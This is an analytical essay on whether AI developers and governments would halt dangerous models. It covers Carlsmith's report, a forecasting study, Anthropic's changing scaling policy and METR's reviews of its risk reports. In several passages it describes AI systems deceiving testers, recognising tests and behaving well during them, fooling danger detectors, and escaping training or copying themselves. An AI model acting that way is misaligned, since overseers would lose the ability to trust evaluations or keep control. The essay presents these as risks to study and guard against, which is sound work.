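# Whether developers and governments would stop the deployment of AI systems known to be dangerous

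## The argument that warning signs would bring a halt

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. A common reply is that people do not knowingly use machines that may kill them. On this view, a dangerous system would show warning signs, its makers or a government would notice them, and someone would stop its use before a catastrophe happened. Whether this reply holds depends on how companies and governments respond to evidence of danger, which is a question of incentives and institutions as much as technology.

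Deployment means putting an AI system to real work, either for the public or inside the company that built it. Release is deployment to people outside the developer, from a few chosen partners to the general public. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model without release, for example to write code or do AI research. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses a similar definition of deployment in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He says deployment begins when a system leaves the test environment for "a position of real-world influence", even if it acts only through people who follow its instructions. He adds that this sometimes happens gradually, through many small decisions that each give the system a little more influence.

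Restraint is a decision by a developer or government to delay, limit or stop training or deployment because of danger. OpenAI's slowdown over its Astra model in 2026 is an example. A halt is stronger because it stops the dangerous use altogether until someone has dealt with the danger. Offering a risky model only to vetted customers, or releasing it unchanged after a three-month delay, is restraint but not a halt.

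A warning sign is any evidence of danger that comes before a catastrophe, including a test result. A warning shot is a warning sign that is a real event, causes or nearly causes harm, and is visible outside the developer. (Carlsmith uses "warning shot" more loosely, for misbehaviour in weak systems, even inside a contained test.) A system is known to be dangerous when the people making decisions about it have evidence that would lead a careful outsider to see a serious chance of severe harm. The danger may be suspected, with hints that nobody has followed up; disputed, with informed people interpreting the same findings differently; or established, with little room for honest doubt. Under this definition, a system can be known to be dangerous even if the executives who have the evidence have persuaded themselves that it is safe.

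### The argument and the people who hold it

Carlsmith is worried about AI, but he gives several reasons to expect that people would stop deploying dangerous systems. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, he points out, we would expect people to stop flying. If nobody could make a cleaning robot that was safe around cats, manufacturers would have trouble selling cleaning robots. Accidents are also expensive. He cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 led to about $20 billion in direct costs. A large enough disaster would also harm the people who caused it, so everyone involved in making a doomsday virus, for example, has a strong reason to prevent its release.

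Put as premises, and as strongly as the material allows, the argument runs like this:

1. Progress is gradual enough that weaker systems misbehave before stronger ones can do irreparable harm, so warning signs come first.
2. The developer, or someone else with the power to act, recognises those signs for what they are.
3. A system known to be dangerous is a bad bet for its developer. Unreliable products fail, accidents bring lawsuits and lost orders, and the worst accident would kill the decision-makers and their families. The developer therefore holds the system back, inside the company as well as outside.
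4. Rivals face the same costs and hold back as well. If one of them does not, a government makes it.
5. The reasons for holding back last as long as the danger does, so the hold lasts until someone has removed the danger.

It follows that clear signs of danger would bring a halt in time. The argument relies mainly on self-preservation and commercial sense, not unusual virtue. It also allows for mistakes, because if failures grow more severe over time, a society that ignores one can still respond to the next. Carlsmith grants that a frightening incident could lead to recalls, new laws, international agreements, and even bans that would otherwise seem unthinkable. He notes that people have already held back from human cloning, and that the safety of medicines has not generally collapsed even though drug companies gain a good deal from being first to market. Ben Garfinkel, whom he quotes as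 an example of the optimistic view, expected in 2020 that people "won't plough ahead creating systems that keep failing in this horrible, confusing way".

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, have defended much the same view. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that after eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls, the two groups disagreed almost as much as before. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million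 people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute's summary of the project, lists how well society would respond to danger as one of four key sources of the disagreement.

The sceptics made a similar argument. One, whom the researchers call James, wrote that "humans act like an immune system". He thought an AI that did something bad by 2030 would provoke a reaction, so such an event would not be enough on its own to raise his forecast. Another, Kim, wrote that "the more powerful AI becomes, the more everyone in the world will care". The worried participants answered that the world had come close to nuclear war several times and had handled climate change poorly, that regulation tends to arrive years after the first problems, and that the number of less careful developers would probably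 grow.

James also noticed an awkward problem with his position, which the researchers call the warning paradox. His forecast was low partly because he expected alarmed safety researchers to act, while theirs might be high partly because people like him were relaxed. If enough people are confident that others will respond, the response weakens. James called it interesting, and perhaps unwise, that he had more faith in the researchers' progress than they did.

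Eight of the eleven sceptics would have become more worried if the answer to one question about escalating warning shots turned out to be yes, and only two would have become less worried. Among the seven worried participants who answered, four would have become less worried, presumably because they thought such events would alert people to the danger. So most of the sceptics did not see a run of bad incidents as reassuring. The groups were closer on regulation. All eleven worried participants and six of the sceptics would have lowered their estimates if the AI regulation in question came about. These results don't show how common the optimistic argument is, since the organisers picked the 22 participants because they disagreed. The 0.12% figure doesn't measure confidence in a halt either, because the sceptics also thought that killing everyone is very hard and that AI would not displace humans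 as the main force in the world until about 2450. Either belief would keep the number small.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a dangerous system would be stopped earlier, before it did serious harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and then ignores traffic laws or steals. They say this behaviour would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". They argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has proved itself in less critical work, and that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They cite self-driving cars as evidence. The cautious company, Waymo, leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its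 self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

That example supports the optimist, but it is a favourable one, because a car crash is visible and investigators can usually trace it to the car. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently because its harms are hard to trace to a product, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They also describe Epic's hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals, so a system proven in safer conditions may still fail in use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves military AI aside and lists ways its optimism might prove wrong: the competitive gains from AI might be exceptional, a very large company might bring down much of civilisation with it before the market could punish it,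 or a system might escape from an obscure user and copy itself.

Both men have since tied their view to conditions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view unless and until there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. In a separate online note, he called the human bottleneck in AI research essential for remaining in control. He wrote that control could break when the loop closes fully, and that this point is a better target for regulation than limits on computing power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call existing institutions a source of stability that needs serious reform. This optimism is narrower than "immediate shutdown and redesign", and the danger point it identifies is inside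 the developer, where customers can't see it.

The dialogue *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence) challenges the claim that fear would lead to restraint. In it, Bob argues that small catastrophes will come before large ones and that people will then coordinate, since no one wants to die. Alice replies that many will take a sign of danger as a reason to hurry, so that the right side gets the technology first. She adds that a company that has invested heavily in a model will be tempted to keep training it until the "danger detector light" turns off, which may only mean that the model has learned to fool the detector. The dialogue offers little evidence that people would behave this way, but it shows a gap in Bob's argument, because the wish to stay alive is a reason to stop only for someone who believes that stopping is safer.

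### How a developer decides

Carlsmith's answer to the optimist starts from an account of the decision itself. He imagines a group, at a company or in a government, choosing whether to deploy a system or do something else: run more tests, retrain it, scrap it. Two things settle the choice. One is what they believe about the system's safety. The other is what they expect to gain and lose if it is safe, and what they expect to gain and lose if it is not. He draws this as a diagram and calls it a toy model, since real decision-makers seldom calculate. In symbols, they deploy when

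(1 − q) × B + q × (b − C) > A

where q is the probability they give to the system's being dangerous, B is the benefit to them of deploying a safe system, b is the benefit they would still collect from a dangerous one, C is the cost to them of the harm, and A is the value of their best alternative. If the alternative is worth nothing either way (A = 0), they deploy whenever q is below B / (B + C − b).

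If, for illustration, B = 10, b = 4 and C = 94, the threshold is 10 / 100, so the group deploys if it puts the danger below 10%. If the harm still costs society 94 but the company would bear only 44 of it, the threshold doubles to 20%. Self-preservation, which the optimist emphasizes, lowers the threshold. If the decision-makers count their own deaths as a cost of 9,994, they refuse to deploy at any danger above 0.1%. A close rival lowers A, because waiting then means losing ground, and so raises the risk the group will accept.

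The point about self-preservation is strong, and Carlsmith accepts that it sets AI apart from climate change, where the people who emit carbon mostly suffer little of the harm, and only later. But he doubts that self-preservation would be enough to prevent deployment. A single decision to deploy may add very little to the chance of disaster, even when many such decisions together add a lot. And people have often risked their lives for power, glory, national strength or scientific discovery, especially when they thought the risk was small and the reward large. He expects some people would knowingly accept a real, though probably not overwhelming, chance of their own death.

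The probability q is also a belief, and it can be far from the truth. According to Carlsmith, it depends on how hard the developer has looked, how good its tests are, how closely the tests resemble real use, what past experience has taught the field, and whether the system itself has misled its testers. Aviation has no counterpart to the last of these, because planes can't deceive their testers. The benefits include not only profit but also curing diseases, prestige, the momentum of discovery, and stopping somebody else from getting there first, and several of these arrive even if the system later turns out to be dangerous.

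Carlsmith's most damaging objection to the comparison with planes is that an AI system can be excellent at its job and still be dangerous, whereas a plane that crashes has failed at its job. He agrees with the optimist that nobody will deliberately deploy an obviously useless system, and that an AI that cannot follow instructions or understand what people want will fail in the market. He worries about systems that follow instructions, pass the tests and produce things people badly want, but remain liable to seek power in unintended ways once conditions change.

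Carlsmith illustrates this with a thought experiment. Scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, clean energy technology and winning military strategies. They have no wish to help people for its own sake, and in some circumstances they would take power. Then a pandemic begins. People would feel intense pressure to ask the chimpanzees for a vaccine, and afterwards they would want help winning elections, curing cancers and making fortunes. Carlsmith thinks that even people who know or strongly suspect the danger may find the temptation to use the chimpanzees "simply too great".

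The story casts doubt on the premises that people would recognise the danger and that they would then stop, because good performance makes the danger harder to see and the system harder to give up. Carlsmith finds it plausible that at some point nearly every responsible actor will know that certain capable systems tend to seek power, and that the systems will be used anyway. He is also wary of relying on warnings. More capable systems can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch, so visible incidents may become rarer while the underlying fault remains. Some repairs only hide a fault. For example, a developer who penalises a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that testers can detect. A company might then end its pause, believing that it has solved the problem.

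In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in the wider argument. He gave a 65% chance that building AI systems with advanced abilities, planning and strategic awareness would become possible and affordable by 2070; 80% that there would be strong incentives to build them; 40% that making them safe would be much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy; 65% that they would then seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage; 40% that this would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity; and 95% that this outcome would count as an existential catastrophe. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and their product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He called the numbers unstable, and found that low and high inputs moved the 2021 result between roughly 1% and 40%. The estimates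 already account for the optimist's argument. He left a 35% chance that the trillion-dollar damage never happens partly because he expected a good number of warning shots first and thought people might respond to them adequately.

### The steps that must hold

For a halt to happen, several things must go right in order. People with the power to act must recognise the danger. Then either the developer and its rivals hold back, or a government compels them. The hold must also cover use inside the company, and it must last until someone has dealt with the danger. As a formula:

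P(stopped) = P(recognised) × [P(developer and rivals hold back) + P(they do not) × P(a government compels them)] × P(the hold covers internal use and lasts)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. For example, the last probability is the chance that a hold is complete and lasting, given that there is a hold. Two cases show the arithmetic.

| Step | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
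|---|---|---|
| Those with power to act recognise the danger | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| The developer and its rivals hold back | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| If they do not, a government compels them | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The hold covers internal use and lasts | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a halt | about 24% | about 78% |

The pessimistic figure is 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) × 0.6, and the optimistic figure is 0.95 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7) × 0.9. The inputs are invented, and nobody has measured any of them, but the exercise does show how the steps fit together. Company restraint and government action can substitute for each other, so in the pessimistic case raising either from 0.3 to 0.7 lifts the result from 24% to about 38%. Nothing can substitute for recognizing the danger or for a halt that is complete and lasting. Even if governments were certain to step in wherever companies failed, the pessimistic case would reach only 0.8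 × 0.6, or 48%.

The steps are also correlated. Each is more likely when the danger is clearly established, because the board, rivals and ministers all see it and nobody is in a hurry to lift the hold, and less likely when the evidence is murky. If the two columns are equally likely to describe the world, the chance of a halt is the average of 24% and 78%, about 51%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives about 49%, a slight underestimate, because good conditions tend to occur together. Correlation can also weaken the government backstop. Companies are most likely to keep deploying when the evidence is disputed, and a government then has less to act on, so its chance of compelling them to stop in those cases may be well below its chance in general.

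Long chains also mislead in a simpler way, because almost any outcome looks unlikely once someone splits it into enough steps. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%. Carlsmith warns of this in his own six-step argument. He says people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, and they hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step drags the total down. As a partial check, he restated his case in three steps and again reached about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to his original numbers by then. Which outcome looks improbable depends a good deal on which one a person splits into steps, and both camps in the forecasting study used such chains. The sceptics said that extinction needs many things to go wrong, while one of the worried participants answered that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival needs many things to go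 right.

A halt could also be unlikely without catastrophe being likely. The severe harm that people feared may not occur, and people may contain a system that misbehaves after deployment. Carlsmith gave a 60% chance that the world would avoid permanent disempowerment even after trillion-dollar failures. However, a company could also lose control of a model it never decided to deploy. The formula treats deployment as a decision, but Carlsmith also considers what he calls unintentional deployment, in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence that nobody chose to give it.

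## How evidence of danger is judged and disputed

Most of the people who judge whether an AI system is dangerous work for the company that built it. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time, usually publish a safety framework that says what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. The framework lists capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs more protection, such as being able to find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. These protections, called safeguards, include refusals, monitoring, restricted access and better security.

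### From a test score to a verdict

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In June 2026 it published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5, done before the model's developer, Anthropic, released it (METR, 2026). METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for a quick upper bound on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

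The tests set only a lower bound on Mythos 5's ability because the model did well on the hardest tasks available, and METR would have needed harder ones to learn more. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the scores, the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR added that a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

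Comparing a result with a threshold also takes judgement, because thresholds describe effects in the world and tests measure something narrower. Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that took effect in February 2026, a model crosses the threshold for AI research when Anthropic judges that it could double the pace at which AI advanced between 2018 and 2024. No test can measure this directly, so staff have to infer it from task scores, colleagues' opinions and signs of how fast their own research is moving. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify which evaluations would settle the matter. It had already dropped fixed tests in 2024 because it thought they might miss new risks or be too cautious.

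Judgements of danger can rest on very little evidence. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 report that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought the evidence inadequate to establish this. METR found that most of the tests of autonomy had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart, so the verdict on capability depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

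Anthropic's own experts write its risk reports, and separate internal reviewers criticise them. Under the February policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, are told afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

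The same policy required outside review only when a report covered a "highly capable" model, meaning one that had crossed the AI research threshold, and Anthropic had redacted the report significantly. Anthropic's leaders judged both conditions, so the company itself decided whether a report needed outside review. There were some checks on this, as staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted report and object anonymously, and Anthropic worked with METR on several reviews during the year.

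### Who has to prove what

Saying that a model has met a threshold means that the evidence puts it above that threshold. OpenAI's finding on its Astra model, "We cannot rule it out", is weaker and means only that the model might be above the threshold. A developer may be unable to rule this out because a result was alarming, because its tests were too easy to show anything, or because it ran no tests.

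A dispute over how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research shows how little can separate "not yet" from "we cannot rule it out". In its public report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If the best estimate were 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), the chance that the true factor exceeded 2 would be about 46%. "Not yet 2" and "we cannot rule out 2" would then both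 be accurate, but readers would probably draw opposite conclusions from them.

When the size of a risk is disputed, whether a model is deployed can depend on who has the burden of proof. If opponents must prove danger, the developer stops only when even the lowest informed estimate of the risk is above the acceptable limit. If the developer must prove safety, it deploys the model only when the highest estimate is below that limit. Suppose the estimates range from 0.2% to 4% and the limit is 1%. Neither side can prove its case, so the model is deployed if the burden is on opponents and withheld if it is on the developer. The wider the range of estimates, the more often the outcome depends on who has the burden. When tests can no longer give an upper bound on the risk, as with Mythos 5, test scores alone will never satisfy a rule that requires proof of safety.

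The burden of proof in Anthropic's framework has changed over time. The October 2024 version required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so doubt counted against the model. In the February 2026 version, the threshold for AI research takes effect once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it, so doubt is less of an obstacle. Anthropic also recommended that every frontier developer past a threshold make "a strong argument" that its systems would not cause catastrophe, which would put the burden back on the developer. But Anthropic said it could not commit on its own to following this recommendation.

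Medicine regulators put the burden of proof on manufacturers, who can meet it through clinical trials with established methods. AI developers have no comparable way to assess the danger that people lose control of a system. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls the science of this danger "nascent". In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the benchmarks. She also considers companies' claims too vague to verify or disprove. Requiring proof of safety might therefore block every advanced model, including safe ones, but allowing deployment unless danger is proven could let through a model that nobody knows how to test.

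### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings. A misaligned model has goals or habits that its makers did not intend, and the worry is that such a model would do catastrophic harm if given real responsibilities. The report covered models up to 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous rating, as the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

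Anthropic's argument had eight main claims. Two were that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment throughout their behaviour that Anthropic didn't know about. Other claims dealt with faults that Anthropic already knew about or that appeared only in particular contexts, and with how well its safeguards would limit the damage.

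Anthropic offered four arguments that hidden, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely. They drew on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training of these particular models, and its alignment tests. It judged that some of these arguments made such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Modest arguments can still make a strong case together if they are independent. For example, if each halved the odds of hidden misalignment, all four would divide the odds by sixteen. But if a model can recognise tests and behave well during them, several of the arguments could fail for the same reason, and the four together might come closer to only halving the odds. Anthropic acknowledged, as one limitation of its case, that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

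In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument. They used only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

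METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from the July models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version of the report included examples, withheld from the public version, that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

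METR's agreement therefore gives little assurance about stronger models. Anthropic's policy allows a safety case to rely heavily on a model's limited abilities while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy calls for a case that draws on internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage. METR had doubts about the monitoring and the evidence about tendencies. Kinniment and colleagues' findings on AI research suggest that the limits on capability that persuaded the reviewers are also disappearing. However, three people reading one document cannot settle how good a company's safeguards are, and some may work better than the report showed and others worse.

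Anthropic widened outsiders' access after the reviewers had started. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did, and said they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR used extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

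More access did not end the uncertainty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

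Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that rival companies can copy what works, scientists outside the industry can form their own views, and everyone can tell good evaluators from lenient ones. She accepts that redactions will always leave gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes objections in the August report without changing its conclusions. Publishing more evidence would not fix that problem, but it would make it easier for outsiders to see.

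### Why a developer may not declare a threshold crossed

Crossing a threshold can be expensive, and the company that would pay usually decides whether it has happened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic gave this conflict of interest as one reason for rewriting its policy. Under the old rules, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

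Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and it would lose 8 units by declaring this. If it doesn't declare and the model has crossed the threshold, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out, in which case it would lose 50. The expected loss from staying quiet is 0.5 × 0.2 × 50, or 5, so the developer has an incentive not to declare. Declaring would become the better choice if the chance of exposure doubled, which would raise the expected loss from staying quiet to 10, or if the loss from declaring fell to 4.

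Anthropic now has less to lose by declaring a risk unacceptable, partly because it dropped its commitment to pause. That should make its declarations more honest, but less important, since they commit the company to less. On balance, Williams and Freund accept this tradeoff because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They warn, though, that if a company publishes a finding of unacceptable risk and carries on, it won't cause the alarm that a pause would have. They also want more outside checking, since Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact.

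Researchers choose which tests to run, how hard to push a model during them and how much weight to give a colleague's enthusiasm. When models already score near the maximum on the tests and the decision depends on a staff survey, a slight bias in each choice may be enough to keep a model below the danger threshold, even if no one lies.

### How the AI research threshold moved

Companies can also change the thresholds they use to judge danger. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI research since introducing it in October 2024. It first covered systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 the company split it into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the improvement of AI systems. For models at the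 lower level, Anthropic promised an affirmative case explaining how it had made the risks acceptably low.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed the lower level. Williams and Freund point out that the one remaining threshold, two years of progress in one year, was the measure Anthropic had previously used for the higher level. The rewrite also replaced the promise of an affirmative case with a recommendation to the whole industry. In August the company updated the threshold again.

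These changes can reasonably be defended. The people who wrote the early thresholds had never seen a model come close to reaching them, and a definition that looked sensible in 2024 may turn out to describe something harmless or impossible to measure. A model's ability to do a junior researcher's job is also an uncertain guide to how much it will speed up a whole laboratory's work. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards in February and that the policy should keep changing as models do.

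The timing is still grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic removed the lower level in the same month as the risk report whose conclusion about capability rested mainly on 16 employees' opinions. A model that could replace a junior researcher would have required an affirmative case under the old rules but might require nothing under the new ones. The public record can't show whether approaching that level influenced the decision to remove it. A developer could remove some of the doubt by continuing to report whether each model meets the old definition, which would keep a fixed standard for comparison.

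### Agreeing on the risk and disagreeing about stopping

Better evidence would settle some of these disputes, but people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether to stop. Under Carlsmith's decision rule, a developer that bears only part of the harm will accept more risk than society would. Suppose release brings the developer 10 units of benefit whether or not a catastrophe follows, and a catastrophe would do it 200 units of harm. The developer would stop if the risk exceeded 10 / 200, or 5%. If release brought society the same benefit but the catastrophe would do it 10,000 units of harm, society would stop above 0.1%.

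Now suppose everyone accepts a figure of 1%. The developer goes ahead because it expects to lose 2 and gain 10, but society would stop because it expects to lose 100 for the same gain. An executive who calls the model safe enough and a critic who calls it reckless may therefore both fully accept the same evaluation.

The comparison changes if release also benefits people outside the company, for instance through new medicines. At a 1% risk, release would be worthwhile for society if its total benefit to everyone exceeded 100, ten times the developer's gain. Developers often argue that the public benefits are large, and they can be right, but the dispute is then about the size of those benefits, which no capability test will resolve.

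The developer's and society's stopping points also affect how much each wants to investigate the risk. If experts can say only that the risk lies between 0.05% and 3%, the developer would go ahead anywhere in that range, so a more precise estimate would not change its decision. Society's limit of 0.1% falls inside the range, so the same research is very valuable to everyone else. This may partly explain why developers invest too little in tests that could put an upper bound on the risk. Liability would narrow the gap between the two stopping points by making the company bear more of the harm, although no company could pay for the worst outcomes.

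### Acting on doubt

Under a precautionary rule, a developer holds a model back when it cannot rule out serious danger, even if people still disagree about whether the danger is real. The rule also weakens the developer's incentive to leave safety questions unanswered, because they delay deployment.

A precautionary rule can produce many false alarms. Imagine 1,000 release decisions in which 10 of the models are dangerous, the same 1% as before. Suppose the rule holds back 9 of the dangerous models and also 300 of the 990 safe ones, because nobody could show they were safe. There would be about 33 false alarms for every dangerous model caught. If each of the 309 held releases was worth 10 to its developer, developers would give up 3,090. Avoiding nine catastrophes would save them 1,800 and save society 90,000. On these invented numbers, the rule would greatly benefit society but leave the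 companies that have to follow it worse off.

Repeated false alarms could also wear down support for the rule, since staff and customers would see many delays and no disasters. Anthropic came to think that one threshold in its early policy was too low. It covered autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, and reaching it would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. In 2024 the company decided that those abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not need such protection, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further evaluation.

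The result depends heavily on how long a hold lasts. The calculation assumes that a held release loses all its value, but a model that waits a few weeks for better tests may lose only a tenth. Developers would then lose about 309, well below the 1,800 they save, so the rule would benefit even them. A mild first response would also reduce their losses. In its February policy, Anthropic raised the possibility of earlier thresholds that would be easier to measure and would trigger less demanding safeguards, so that an early doubt would lead to closer monitoring before anyone had to consider a halt.

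## What developers have promised to do

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. It wanted to decide what it would do about a dangerous model before a launch date or a rival's progress could influence the decision. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, but some governments now require large developers to publish one.

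### How a stopping rule works

Developers' promises were originally conditional. A developer would name a capability threshold and the safeguards a model would need beyond it, and promise to hold back any model that reached the threshold until those safeguards were ready.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 deals mainly with people of modest means who want help making chemical or biological weapons. It includes automated filters on users' requests and the model's answers, limits on access, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If t is the date on which a model reaches the threshold and s is the date on which the safeguards are ready, the promised delay is

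delay = max(0, s − t)

If a model reaches the threshold in April and its safeguards won't be ready until July, the developer must wait three months. If the safeguards are ready in March, there is no wait. A developer that starts work on safeguards early may therefore never have to stop. In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the rule was meant partly to put this pressure on its own staff. It says the rule pushed it to build better filters, and it put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 with a burden it considers reasonable. This is evidence that the rule worked, but only in a case where the promise was manageable to keep.

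A developer can also shorten the delay by redefining the threshold or the safeguards. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this, and that the weapons threat came mainly from many users getting access to an unguarded model. This reasoning is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet.

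Anthropic left the safeguards for later levels largely undefined. Some might have been impossible for any single company to put in place. As an example, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". If a safeguard has no completion date, the rule requires an indefinite halt.

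### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive said that AI's general improvement was predictable but the arrival of particular abilities was not (*Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The policy was meant to solve this problem by linking promises to abilities, which doesn't require forecasting when they will arrive.

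Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still describes the policy as a public promise not to build or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. But the policy always had an exception, and Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example given was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, when AI would help with the defence.

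Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception no longer required the other developer to be malicious or catastrophe to be imminent. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards on these grounds, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. In a close race, some developer will often be about to pass a threshold with weaker safeguards, so an exception written for emergencies could now apply to fairly ordinary competition.

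Anthropic had also hoped that the policy would influence others. It expected that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade rivals and governments, and that by the time the most demanding safeguards became necessary, the world would see the danger and help. This resembles the optimist's argument that warning signs lead to a halt. After two and a half years, Anthropic concluded that this part of the policy had mostly not worked. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but found it hard to make a strong case for others to do the same when it was uncertain about the risk itself.

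### Version 3.0

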